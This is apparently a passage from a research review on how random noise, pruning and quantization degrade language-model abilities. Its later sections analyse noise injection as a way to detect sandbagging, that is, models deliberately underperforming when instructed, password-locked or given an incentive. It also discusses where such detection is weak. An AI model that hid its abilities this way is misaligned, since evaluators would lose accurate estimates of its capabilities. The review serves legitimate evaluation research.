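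The six types of response that matched did so in all 50 draws, while sound-alike words never reached significance and unrelated invented words reached it about once. As with the split halves, though, each draw averages over many noisy copies, in this case 4,000. The model also misidentified pictures of some everyday objects that patients named easily, such as a ball, an iron and a rake. Yang and colleagues had not predicted this failure from the lack of sounds.

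Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set weights to zero instead of adding noise. They used five models with about 1 billion parameters each and damaged one type of matrix in one layer at a time, zeroing a random 25, 50 or 75% of its weights, or all of them. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check 112,426 of the resulting texts for symptoms on a clinical list. Vague or formulaic text was slightly more common after damage to the feed-forward layers, while problems with fluency and word form were more common after damage to attention. Most of these differences were small, and the largest shift in any one symptom was about 2 percentage points. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage.

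Depth had a clearer effect. Problems with grammar and meaning came mostly from damage to early layers, while false starts and similar problems peaked about 60% of the way through the network. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect, yet Badkur and Dak ruined their model's answers by perturbing a layer about 90% of the way through. The results may differ because zeroing a matrix only removes its contribution, whereas noise at twice the spread of the weights adds a large meaningless signal that every later layer receives. Which layers matter under zeroing may therefore be a poor guide to which matter under noise.

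The models differed from patients in more ways here. Roll and colleagues used the same list to score 6,000 human texts, five-sixths of them from people with aphasia. Unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of the human texts and 14.4% of the models' texts. Difficulty finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the models'. Repetition loops were more common in the models' texts, at 43.4% compared with 10.9% for the humans. In a smaller set labelled by human experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

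A model stuck in a loop, repeating a phrase, will fail a test of arithmetic, recall or planning if it has to write the answer, so damage to the writing process alone can make several abilities appear to fail together. Roll and colleagues point out that greedy decoding makes loops more likely. Model size also matters, since damaging a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model produced no detectable symptoms.

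### Recall from memory and use of the prompt

The oldest large body of evidence that some capabilities fail at lower noise than others concerns whether a language model answers from facts stored in its weights during training or from information in its prompt. Using examples or other information in the prompt is called in-context learning.

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters. For each task, they found the largest share of weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. When the model had to recall facts, the limit was 30% of weights on one set of questions and 40% on another. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the limit rose to 50–60%.

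A model might still ignore the passage and answer from memory, so Jin and colleagues used passages with made-up answers that contradicted the facts and asked the model to follow the passage. The limit rose to 70%. They also gave models labeled numerical examples and asked for the label of a new one, which requires finding a rule and not just copying an answer. The limit for this task was 60%.

The two pruning methods gave impressively consistent results, but differences in task difficulty could explain the pattern. Copying an answer from a passage is easier than remembering it, and the undamaged model presumably does it with a larger margin. The labelling task is better evidence because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

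The same order appeared when Jin and colleagues compared undamaged models of different sizes. This suggests that recall fails first because facts take up storage space, and a network with fewer weights has less of it. Random noise leaves the number of weights unchanged, so it may not affect recall in the same way. But noise also makes each weight less precise, which reduces how much it can reliably store. Pruning experiments alone can't show whether the number of weights or their precision matters more.

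### Recall and reasoning

Later studies compared recall with reasoning, and their results conflict. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, rounded the weights of Qwen3 and Llama-3 models to different numbers of bits. They sorted 14 benchmarks into memorization, application of knowledge, and reasoning, and fitted a curve to each group. With everything except the number of bits B held fixed, the curve is

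−ln(a) = constant × (log₂ B)^β

Here a is accuracy above chance, rescaled so that a perfect score is 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. The left side acts like a loss, which is zero for a perfect score and grows as accuracy falls. The more negative β is, the faster the loss rises as bits are removed.

For Qwen3, β was −0.96 for memorization and −1.36 for reasoning. Going from 4 bits to 3 therefore multiplies the loss by about 1.25 for memorization and 1.37 for reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rounding errors build up over the steps of a reasoning problem. At 2 bits, models with at least 4 billion parameters retained some memorization when the settings were chosen carefully, but their reasoning collapsed whatever the settings.

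For Llama-3, however, the values were −1.60 and −1.65, which multiply the loss by 1.45 and 1.47. That is hardly a difference at all.

In the Qwen3 result, reasoning is more sensitive than memorization in terms of β, but it can still retain a larger share of its score if it starts higher. When the loss is multiplied by m, an original score of a becomes a to the power of m. If memorization starts at 0.3 and reasoning at 0.6, going from 4 bits to 3 lowers memorization to 0.22 (74% retention) and reasoning to 0.50 (83% retention).

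In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning. They pruned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, then tested it on four benchmarks. MuSiQue requires the model to recall several facts and connect them. AIME is a hard mathematics competition, FOLIO tests formal logic, and Temporal Sequences requires the model to work out when something could have happened from a schedule in the prompt. The table converts the scores into retention, using a chance level of one in three for FOLIO, one in four for Temporal Sequences, and zero for MuSiQue and AIME.

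| Weights removed | MuSiQue | AIME | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 100% | 101% | 99% |
| 40% | 63% | 90% | 89% | 98% |
| 50% | 58% | 42% | 83% | 96% |
| 60% | 29% | 0% | 70% | 94% |
| 70% | 10% | 0% | 36% | −13% |

Recall starts to fail first, but by 50% hard mathematics has lost more. Testing at only one level would therefore make knowledge seem the fragile ability at 40% and mathematics at 60%. The exact crossing point is uncertain because AIME has just 30 problems and each figure comes from a single run. The −13% is probably a format failure, because picking options at random would have scored higher.

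Results from a second model don't support the claim about knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues removed half the weights of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, its AIME score fell from 66.7% to 30.0% while its MuSiQue score hardly changed. But the undamaged model had answered only about 1% of the MuSiQue questions exactly right, so its score could not have fallen much.

Milder rounding barely separates the two abilities. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, tested factual recall in Llama3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. The models recalled facts about as well as the originals at 8 bits and somewhat less well at 4 bits, though rounding occasionally improved recall. Losses tended to be greater for types of fact the original model had not fully mastered, as one would expect if answers with small margins fail first.

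Wang and colleagues also asked questions that required recalling two facts in sequence, such as who a person is and then something about them. Accuracy on the first fact fell by up to 30%, while accuracy on the second fell by about 4% on average. Parts of the same recall test can therefore degrade by very different amounts, and a benchmark's average recall score depends on which parts it includes.

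### The orderings that recur

Instruction following held up better than school mathematics in one other set of experiments. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, removed units from the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Scores on GSM8K and MMLU fell, while IFEval scores rose by 46 to 75%. Badkur and Dak found the same pattern with a very different kind of damage, but all three models in the two studies are Llamas. Such a large improvement also raises doubt about what IFEval measures in models this small. Perhaps shorter or plainer responses break fewer formal rules.

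Studies of random hardware faults give mixed evidence. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), faults in computation and memory, including some that corrupted the weights, reduced accuracy by at most 4.25% on multiple-choice reasoning and 5.01% on tasks with generated answers. This is consistent with written answers being more fragile than multiple-choice ones, but the difference is tiny. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) examines faults in a GPU's calculations, which do not change the stored weights. GSM8K was one of the more robust tests, and performance fell most steeply on predicting ordinary text and writing summaries. This shows that mathematics is not fragile under every kind of random damage, but it is only weak evidence against the order that Badkur and Dak found, because a brief fault may spoil one calculation, whereas noise in the weights affects every token.

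Tasks failed in a different order in two compressed models, so a fixed ranking of tasks from hard to easy cannot predict the order for both. In the pruned 70-billion-parameter Llama, AIME collapsed well before FOLIO and Temporal Sequences. But when Zhang and colleagues rounded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 3 bits with a common method, it retained about 72% on FOLIO, 38% on AIME and only 13% on Temporal Sequences. The undamaged Qwen model scored 76% on Temporal Sequences, compared with 100% for the Llama, so the test may have been easy for the large model and borderline for the small one. If so, a task's place in the order depends on how well the particular model can do it.

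There is also a hint that something besides difficulty affects which capabilities fail first. Zhang and colleagues rounded a single feed-forward matrix in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 3 bits and left everything else intact. The table compares the results for a matrix in the first layer and the corresponding one in the last.

| Matrix rounded | AIME | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 81.5% |
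| First layer | 6.7% | 80.4% |
| Last layer | 20.0% | 63.6% |

Each damaged copy scores higher than the other on one test. That satisfies Shallice's stricter criterion for a double dissociation, so if the scores are accurate, a single quantity such as the total amount of damage can't explain them. But the AIME gap amounts to only four problems out of 30, which is too few to be sure. Also, noise spread over the whole network would perturb both matrices at once.

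The most consistent finding is that the ability to choose an answer survives more damage than the ability to write one. This pattern appears under both noise and pruning and in several model families, but it mostly reflects how researchers score tests. The best-supported difference between actual capabilities is that using information in the prompt survives more damage than recalling facts, although nearly all the evidence comes from pruning. Random-noise experiments support the ordering of instruction following and mathematics, but only in Llama models. Whether recall or reasoning fails first depends on the model, the amount of damage and how researchers measure loss.

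None of this shows clearly whether long-horizon planning is fragile or robust. An agent usually reads its goal and the results of its earlier actions from its prompt, which should help planning withstand noise. But it also has to write a long series of correct and readable steps, and damaged models are particularly bad at that.

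## The view that each random draw harms a different mix of capabilities

On this view, each random draw harms some capabilities more than others, but these differences average out over many draws, as in the imaginary network Q. No capability reliably fails first, and a study with only a few draws could find almost any order of failure.

### Opposite deficits from one small network

The classic evidence concerns a reading disorder. One patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found both patterns after damaging a single network that had no separate parts for the two kinds of word, although neuropsychologists would usually take such a pair of patients as a sign that the brain has separate parts for them.

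Plaut's network mapped the letters of a word to its meaning, and then the meaning to its pronunciation. According to Bullinaria, it had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with intermediate layers of only ten units each. Small groups of "clean-up" units shifted a roughly correct meaning or pronunciation towards one the network had learned. The network learned 40 words, and the abstract ones had fewer features of meaning than the concrete ones.

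Plaut then removed connections at random. Removing connections leading from the letters usually harmed abstract words more. Removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning usually harmed concrete words more, because their richer meanings relied more on clean-up. But lesions of the same size in the same place had different effects, and damage in either place sometimes harmed the other kind of word more.

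This is a problem for anyone who argues from pairs of striking cases. Suppose one kind of damage lowers abstract reading by 10 points more than concrete reading on average, and the gap varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 16 patients in 100 will lose more concrete reading than abstract reading. A neuropsychologist who published one of them alongside a typical patient would have a double dissociation from a single kind of damage. Chater points out that even a single dissociation can be useful evidence, because it can count against whole classes of model that fail to reproduce it.

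Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the experiment with a simpler design. Their letter units connected directly to the meaning units, which also connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each network and removed between 10 and 80% of the connections at random. When they cut connections between letters and meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Cutting connections among the meaning units produced only concrete-word deficits. So whether random draws differ in which words they harm more can depend on which connections are cut. Malharin and colleagues set no minimum difference for counting a copy as worse on concrete words, so some of these differences may be slight.

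Bullinaria's main worry about such results is network size. In his work with Chater, double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks gained hidden units. To see why, suppose a unit's total is the sum of n equal contributions, and a lesion removes each with probability one half. The total falls to half its original value on average, with a standard deviation between lesions of 0.5/√n of that value. This is 16% for ten contributions and 1.6% for a thousand, so in a large network every lesion has nearly the same effect.

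If noise worked like this, different draws would have almost identical effects in a language model. But Gaussian noise can raise or lower the total, and the direction varies from draw to draw even in a larger network, where the shift may be smaller relative to the total.

### Five hundred draws around Qwen2.5

Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola looked for such variation in much larger networks. In *Neural Thickets*, they added Gaussian noise with an absolute σ of 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and tested 500 draws on seven tasks. Four tasks were mathematical: GSM8K, two sets of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The other three were writing short programs, putting the sentences of a story in order, and sorting chemical reactions into ten types.

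They first measured what they call solution density, the probability that a random draw improves the original model's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m]

Here θ is the original list of weights and ε is the noise. If the original model scores 60% and 50 of 500 noisy copies score at least 65%, the density for a margin of 5 points is 10%. With a margin of zero, the density on GSM8K rose from 0% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 64% in the 32-billion-parameter model, and the density on Countdown rose from 8% to 60%.

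Gan and Isola let the models choose tokens with some randomness (a temperature of 1), so two runs of the same model will usually get different scores. A draw that changed nothing would match or beat the original about half the time, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that 64% of draws made the large model better at mathematics. The 0% for the smallest model is more informative, because it means that σ = 0.001 reliably damages that model.

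To find out whether the same draws did well on every task, Gan and Isola used an index called spectral discordance. They ranked the draws on each task, calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks, and subtracted the average correlation from 1:

D = 1 − mean correlation between tasks

An invented example with five draws and three tasks shows how it works. A rank of 5 is the best.

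| | Mathematics | Coding | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Draw B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Draw C | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Draw D | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Draw E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The correlation is 0.6 between mathematics and coding, −0.3 between mathematics and stories, and −0.1 between coding and stories. The average is 0.07, so D is 0.93. If all three rankings had been identical, D would have been 0.

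In the Qwen2.5 models, discordance rose steadily with model size. When Gan and Isola plotted individual draws, many ranked high on some tasks and low on others. They conclude that the draws are specialists, in that those that most improve one task tend to hurt others, and more so in larger models.

The index is weaker evidence for a trade-off than it may appear. A discordance of 1 means that the rankings are unrelated on average, not opposed, and some tasks may still move together, as mathematics and coding do in the example. Seven rankings can't all be opposites of one another, so D can't exceed 7/6, or about 1.17, for seven tasks. The ranks also show how draws perform relative to each other, not to the original model. If 64% of draws at least match the original on a task, a draw at the 40th percentile ranks low but is no worse than the original.

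The rise in discordance with model size may also have a mundane explanation. If σ = 0.001 already damages a small model, some draws will do more general damage than others, which lowers their ranks on every task and makes the rankings agree. The same σ does little general damage to a large model, so this source of agreement disappears. Discordance would then rise with size even if larger models had no more specialists around them.

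### Gains without changing the weights

Gan and Isola also combined the best draws into a stronger model. For each task, they picked the 50 draws out of several thousand that scored highest on 200 practice questions, and had them vote on each answer. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%. Gan and Isola do not attribute such gains to sandbagging, and the gains seem to suggest that real experts lie close to the original weights.

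Many of the gains come from how answers are formatted. When 50 of 3,000 noisy copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model voted on GSM8K, they got 86.7% of the 1,319 questions right. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had already produced the right number but not in the place the strict scorer checked. On another 12.3%, the original model's answer was wrong and the vote corrected it. Only 0.7% went from right to wrong. So about three-fifths of the gain came from formatting and two-fifths from reasoning.

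*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains and then tried to get them with less and less noise. Its main model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, scored 66.6% on Countdown alone, and voting across 50 noisy copies raised this to 90.8%. Adding noise to any single block of layers recovered much of this gain. In the first block, adding noise to a single component recovered at least 85% of it.

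They then froze the weights and changed only the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. Each copy received one random number per token in the vocabulary and added these same numbers at every step of every answer. One copy might therefore always be slightly more likely to write "so" and less likely to write "therefore". On MATH-500, one of the sets of competition problems, this raised OLMo from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for weight noise with the same number of draws. Dufour and colleagues also compared the two methods under the original conditions on 28 combinations of model and task. They found no reliable difference in 22, and each method did better in three of the other six.

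Taking a majority vote over repeated answers from an unchanged model sometimes worked as well as adding noise to its weights. Dufour and colleagues asked the unchanged OLMo each Countdown question 50 times, sampling its tokens with some randomness, and took the most common answer. This scored 92.0%, compared with 91.8% for noisy copies of the model. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, the figures were 88.5% and 87.9%, so voting may account for much of the apparent improvement in that model's reasoning. Choosing good noisy copies still helped weaker models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 24.9% on Countdown by voting alone and 33.2% with noisy copies.

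A random draw can rank higher in chemistry, and so look like a specialist, just by favouring one answer. In the matched comparison, noise in the weights raised two Qwen models' chemistry scores from 6–7% to 31.9%, which is exactly what a model would score by always answering with the most common reaction type.

Dufour and colleagues also measured how far noise in the weights acts as a simple shift in the logits. They fixed the text so that a changed token could not affect later ones. At the positions where noise changed OLMo's preferred token, they predicted the new token from the first-order effect of the noise alone.

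| Noise scale σ | Changed tokens that the linear approximation reproduces |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

At σ = 0.001, the effects of many small weight changes mostly add up. By σ = 0.006, they interact so much that the linear approximation is poor. Results from light noise may therefore be of little use for predicting the effects of the stronger noise that would be needed to remove an ability.

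Voting, choosing good draws and shifting the output can produce most of the gains from noisy copies, so those gains need not come from experts hidden nearby in weight space. The draws may still be specialised. Dufour and colleagues did not test whether the draws that helped one language task harmed another, and their language experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters, whereas Gan and Isola went up to 32 billion.

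A linear effect can also be selective. The logit shift from weight noise depends on the input text, so the same draw may help with algebra and hurt with code. In the loss calculation, the first-order term makes individual draws selective. Even a logit shift that is the same for every input could be selective. A copy that is more likely to write the marker before a final answer would do better on GSM8K and gain nothing on a programming test. This is still single-draw selectivity, but it reflects a change in how the copy writes its answers more than a change in separate abilities.

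### How much of the discordance could be measurement error

For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error on 200 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. These errors are independent across tasks, so they make the rankings agree less and push discordance towards 1. Gan and Isola specify 200 questions per task for choosing the voters but don't say how many they used for the discordance scores, and their formula doesn't correct for measurement error.

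The 2.8-point figure probably overstates the noise in the ranking. All the draws answer the same questions, so a harder set lowers every score without changing the ranking, but randomness in each model's answers does change it. Suppose a model always gets 70% of the questions right, always gets 10% wrong and gets the other 20% right half the time. Its accuracy is still 80%, but its score varies between runs by only 1.6 points.

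If V is the variance of the draws' true accuracies and E is the variance of the measurement error, and both are the same for two tasks, then

measured correlation = true correlation × V / (V + E)

The table shows what happens if the true correlation is 0.8, which makes the true discordance only 0.2.

| Standard deviation of true accuracy across draws | Measured discordance, error of 2.8 points | Measured discordance, error of 1.6 points |
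|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 2 points | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 1 point | 0.91 | 0.77 |

So draws that are mostly generalists can look like specialists if their accuracies differ by only a point or two. If the same σ changes larger models less, their draws will also differ less in true accuracy, and measurement error alone will make discordance rise with model size. Testing more draws reduces the sampling error in each correlation, which is only about 0.045 with 500 draws, but it doesn't remove the bias from noisy scores.

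If the original model were run 500 times at a temperature of 1, with no noise in its weights, and each run were treated as a draw, discordance would be close to 1 because luck on one task would be unrelated to luck on the others. Yet all 500 "specialists" would be the same model. This would make a good control. Another would be to score every draw on two separate halves of each test. If the halves rank the draws very differently, the differences between draws are mostly luck. The agreement between halves also gives an estimate of how much to correct the correlations between tasks.

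Dufour and colleagues ran something close to this second control, though only on Countdown. The best single draw of OLMo beat the original by 11 points on the 200 questions they used to choose it, but by only 2.4 points on new questions. Much of the 11-point lead could easily be luck. The luckiest of 1,000 equally good draws would typically score about 3.2 standard errors above the average, or 9 points if the standard error is 2.8 points.

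They also compared a sample of their 50 best draws with randomly chosen ones on 200 new questions. The best draws averaged 69.7%, the random ones 69.4% and the original model 67.7%. Of the 2.0-point improvement, 1.7 points therefore came from something that random draws had in common, and being one of the best draws added only 0.3. This is fairly strong evidence that lasting differences between draws were small for this model and task, but it doesn't rule out larger differences on other tasks or in larger models.

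### Why helpful draws might be common

Gan and Isola suggest that random draws differ more in their effects when the training data is varied. They trained a small network to continue several kinds of curve, such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, and then tested it on straight lines. Networks perturbed by different random draws continued the same opening in different ways, and some fitted the line better than the original network. When they trained the network only on straight lines, the draws hardly differed, and the original network was already nearly perfect. An untrained network had no good solutions nearby. The noise seems to have changed which learned pattern the network used, without adding a new one.

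Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, make a similar argument about language models. They first studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small trained update to each weight matrix. For every input, they recorded how the update changed the model's internal signals, and split this change into an average over all inputs and a remainder specific to that input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, keeping only the average part preserved 85% of the gain in accuracy. Removing the average part still left 61% of the gain, so the two parts overlap a good deal.

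Gröger and colleagues then trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's signals for every input. Mean accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, almost the same as with LoRA (74.5%). A constant vector can't contain the answers to new questions, so the frozen model must already have been able to answer them. They conclude that adaptation mostly pushes a model into a state where it uses an ability it already has, and that this explains why random noise so often produces apparent experts.

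Each input to a weight matrix is the sum of the average input μ and a part r that varies. Adding a noise matrix N to the weights therefore changes the output by Nμ + Nr. Nμ is the same for every input, so the change from each draw includes a random constant shift, and some of these shifts may happen to be useful.

This is only part of an explanation, because Gröger and colleagues trained their vectors, while random vectors can point in almost any direction. On the 17 tasks, the trained vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the constant part of a trained LoRA update, but only 0.06 with the constant part of a random one. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.) Random draws can help often only if many different directions help. That seems plausible for format, since many different changes could make a model more likely to finish with a readable answer.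 It seems less plausible for a skill that requires one particular change.

If adding a constant vector to a model's activations can bring out an ability, adding a different one might suppress an ability without destroying it. A random draw that seemed to remove planning might therefore only have made the model less likely to plan. One could test this by training a single vector per layer on the noisy copy, using a few planning tasks, then checking whether planning returned on unfamiliar ones. If it did, the noise would be a poor safeguard, because the model could still plan in the right circumstances.

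### Individual changes inside a flat basin

Chen and colleagues found that the performance of Qwen2.5-7B stayed nearly flat up to about σ = 0.003, yet Gan and Isola found that draws at σ = 0.001 change scores. Both findings can be right because first-order effects shrink more slowly than the average damage as σ falls. Individual draws can therefore move scores up or down even well within the nearly flat range.

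These changes are also easy to miss on a plot. If accuracy falls from 80% to 0, a 2-point change takes up only 2.5% of the curve's height. Averaging over draws hides the changes further, because the gains and losses cancel out.

The choice of test matters too. The Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters originally solved only about 7 to 14% of Countdown problems, depending on the model and set-up, so a small change in how they wrote their answers could raise the score a lot.

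At low noise, different draws probably affect different tasks, but the lasting differences may be only a point or two. Someone could still search thousands of draws for one that weakened planning and left recall intact. They would need to test that draw again on new tasks, because the best draw in a large search will nearly always look more selective than it is.

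## The view that strategic behaviour fails before ordinary competence

A model that deliberately does badly on a test has to do more than one that simply answers the questions. It has to notice a reason to do badly, work out that wrong answers would help, and then give them. If noise interrupts any of these steps, the model may answer normally and score higher. Tice, Kreer and colleagues suggested in *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment* that strategic underperformance may add complexity that would make it less stable under perturbation than the skill it hides.

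The argument that strategic behaviour fails first because it is more complex is plausible but not decisive, since ordinary tasks also take several steps. A school mathematics problem might need five correct calculations, while deliberate underperformance may take only one decision. If only the number of steps mattered, the mathematics would fail first.

### Three ways to make a model underperform

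In their noise-injection study, Tice and colleagues tested models that underperformed for three different reasons.

- Instruction: the prompt tells the model to do badly.
- Password-locking: researchers fine-tune the model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Supplying the password brings the score back up, which proves that the model still has the ability.
- Incentive only: the prompt gives the model a reason to score badly but never tells it to.

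Only the incentive setting requires all the steps in the hypothesis. An instructed model doesn't have to infer anything, and a password-locked model only has to detect that the password is missing. Results from these models are therefore weaker evidence about strategy than results from the incentive setting.

With five draws at each of 100 noise levels, Tice and colleagues had up to 500 noisy copies of a model. They summarized the results with an improvement ratio:

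improvement ratio = best score of any noisy copy / score without noise

Models that were not sandbagging tended to perform worse as the noise increased, while sandbagging models often improved at some noise level before their performance also collapsed.

The size of the improvement varied widely. One multiple-choice result has a ratio of 10.286, while the best-known result, from the model Mistral Large, has a ratio of 1.5. The smaller ratio is the better evidence, for reasons related to guessing and to what the ratio leaves out.

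### Scores below chance

On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows the answers and avoids them will score worse than one that guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of four-option questions. It gets all of these wrong on purpose and guesses on the rest, so it scores 0.2 × 25%, or 5%. Enough noise would make it pick letters at random and raise its score to 25%, an improvement ratio of 5, although the noisy copy isn't using any knowledge.

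The ratio of 10.286 must come from a model that scored far below chance without noise. No score can exceed 100%, so the model's score without noise was at most 9.7%, and guessing would earn 25%. Tice and colleagues do not tabulate the two scores behind each ratio, and very different pairs would fit. A rise from 7% to 72% would be strong evidence that the knowledge had survived, but a rise from 2.43% to 25% would be no evidence of that, because choosing letters at random would also score about 25%.

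A score this low is suspicious even without adding noise. A model guessing at random on 100 four-option questions would get nine or fewer right less than once in 20,000 tests. A model that scores this badly must either be able to identify many of the correct answers or have some odd bias against them. Noise is most useful as a test for models that score at or above chance, where the score alone raises no suspicion.

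Position bias can also distort scores. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes models that tend to choose particular answer positions when told to underperform. A model that always picks the third of four options will score about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly across positions. If they are not, noise that shifts its preference to another position could raise or lower the score without affecting any knowledge. Shuffling the options several times and averaging the scores would largely remove this problem.

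GSM8K, a school mathematics test, is a better guide because a random number is almost never the right answer. A noisy copy that scores higher on it must have solved problems rather than guessed. Tice and colleagues measured how often a single draw of noise was enough for their method to succeed, and the rate was lowest on GSM8K. That would be expected if randomness accounts for part of the improvement on multiple-choice tests, but also if noise damages multi-step calculation more than it damages choosing a letter, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes.

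### Why a higher score does not prove that strategy fails first

Even a real recovery of skill leaves the order of failure open. To see this, let u be the share of questions on which a noisy copy still underperforms, b its accuracy on those questions, and c its accuracy when it tries. Then

score = u × b + (1 − u) × c

The table applies this to an imaginary model that scores 80% when it tries and 10% when it underperforms.

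| Effect of the noise | Questions on which it still underperforms (u) | Accuracy when it tries (c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 80% | 10% |
| Skill mostly gone, underperformance mostly intact | 90% | 20% | 11% |
| Both half gone | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Underperformance mostly gone, skill mostly intact | 10% | 72% | 66% |

When noise has destroyed half of the underperformance and half of the skill, the score is 25%, an improvement ratio of 2.5. So the ratio can be well above 1 even if strategy and competence are equally fragile, because the original score is too low to fall much and every question on which the model stops underperforming is a chance to raise it, even when the model's skill is badly damaged.

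What separates the cases is how close the best score comes to the model's full ability. If equally fragile strategy and skill faded together in this example, the score would never rise much above 25%. A noisy copy that scored 66% would have to have lost most of its underperformance while keeping most of its skill. The natural measure is therefore the share of the hidden ability that comes back:

recovery = (noisy score − original score) / (full score − original score)

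In the table, recovery is 21% when underperformance and skill are both half gone, and 80% when underperformance has mostly failed first. Researchers can usually measure the full score by supplying the password, or by leaving out the instruction or the incentive. They could also test each noisy copy with and without the reason to underperform. This would give c directly, and then u, and show whether underperformance or skill had declined more in that copy.

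### Mistral Large

By this standard, the Mistral Large result is impressive. The model, which has about 120 billion parameters, was given only an incentive to do badly, and it got 66.6% of 30 problems right. Two noisy copies got all 30 right, and their answers no longer mentioned the incentive. In those two copies, the underperformance was gone and the tested skill was intact, as the hypothesis predicts.

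Guessing can't explain the rise, because 66.6% is already above chance on any ordinary test. Luck can't explain it either, at least if each problem is an independent attempt. A model with a two-thirds chance of getting each problem right would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 tries, so the chance of seeing even one perfect score among 500 copies would be about 1 in 400.

However, the result comes from one model, 30 problems and two copies. A perfect score on 30 problems is also compatible with some loss of skill, because a copy with a true accuracy of 95% would get all of them right about one time in five. The prompt that led the model to underperform was also brittle. If small changes to the wording also stop the model underperforming, the noise may have had little more effect than a light edit of the prompt. The behaviour would then have been fragile because it was marginal to begin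 with, rather than because it was strategic.

### Taking the best of many noisy copies

The improvement ratio uses the best score from a large search, so it will usually exceed 1 even if noise has no effect. Suppose every noisy copy has the same true accuracy as the original, and its measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 5 independent scores is 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, the best of 50 is 2.25 above, and the best of 500 is 3.04 above. The table gives the resulting improvement ratios.

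| True accuracy | Best of 5 | Best of 50 | Best of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| 80% | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.08 |

These figures are upper estimates for a real sweep. Copies made from the same draw at neighbouring noise levels are nearly the same model, so their scores are not independent, and copies with a lot of noise are too damaged to score well. But the inflation is mild for a model that scores 80% and severe for one that scores 10%, and sandbagging models have low scores.

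Control models, which are not sandbagging, go through the same search, so they can show how much inflation there is, but only if they start from a score similar to the sandbagging model's. A control that starts at 85% can't have a ratio above 1.18, because its score can't exceed 100%, while a sandbagging model that starts at 20% can have a ratio as high as 5. Some of the difference in ratios between sandbagging models and controls therefore comes from their different starting scores.

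The ideal control would be a weaker model that scores 20% on the same test without sandbagging. If noise raised the sandbagging model's score to 60% and left the weaker model's near 20%, neither luck nor the low starting point could explain the difference. Retesting the best copy on new questions would also help.

Another reason to want such a control is that random draws sometimes raise the scores of models that were given no reason to sandbag, often by changing how they present their answers. In later adversarial tests, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the effect was much weaker in fine-tuned models, and that noise raised scores whether or not the underperformance was deliberate. Noise seems to test for a gap between a model's score and its ability, but it is a poor test of why the gap exists, and the claim that *strategy* is fragile depends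 on the reason for the gap.

### Strategy, instructions or attention to the prompt

When noise stops a model from deliberately underperforming, at least three failures could explain the change. The model might no longer connect the incentive with a plan to give wrong answers, which would be a failure of strategy. It might have lost its general ability to follow instructions. Or it might no longer take in some part of the prompt, and so never form a plan.

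The Mistral Large result can't be a simple failure to follow an instruction to do badly, because there was no such instruction. It fits a failure of attention rather well. The two successful copies didn't mention the incentive, so they may not have detected it, or they may have detected it without including it in their written reasoning. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of what influenced its answer, and omissions are especially hard to interpret.

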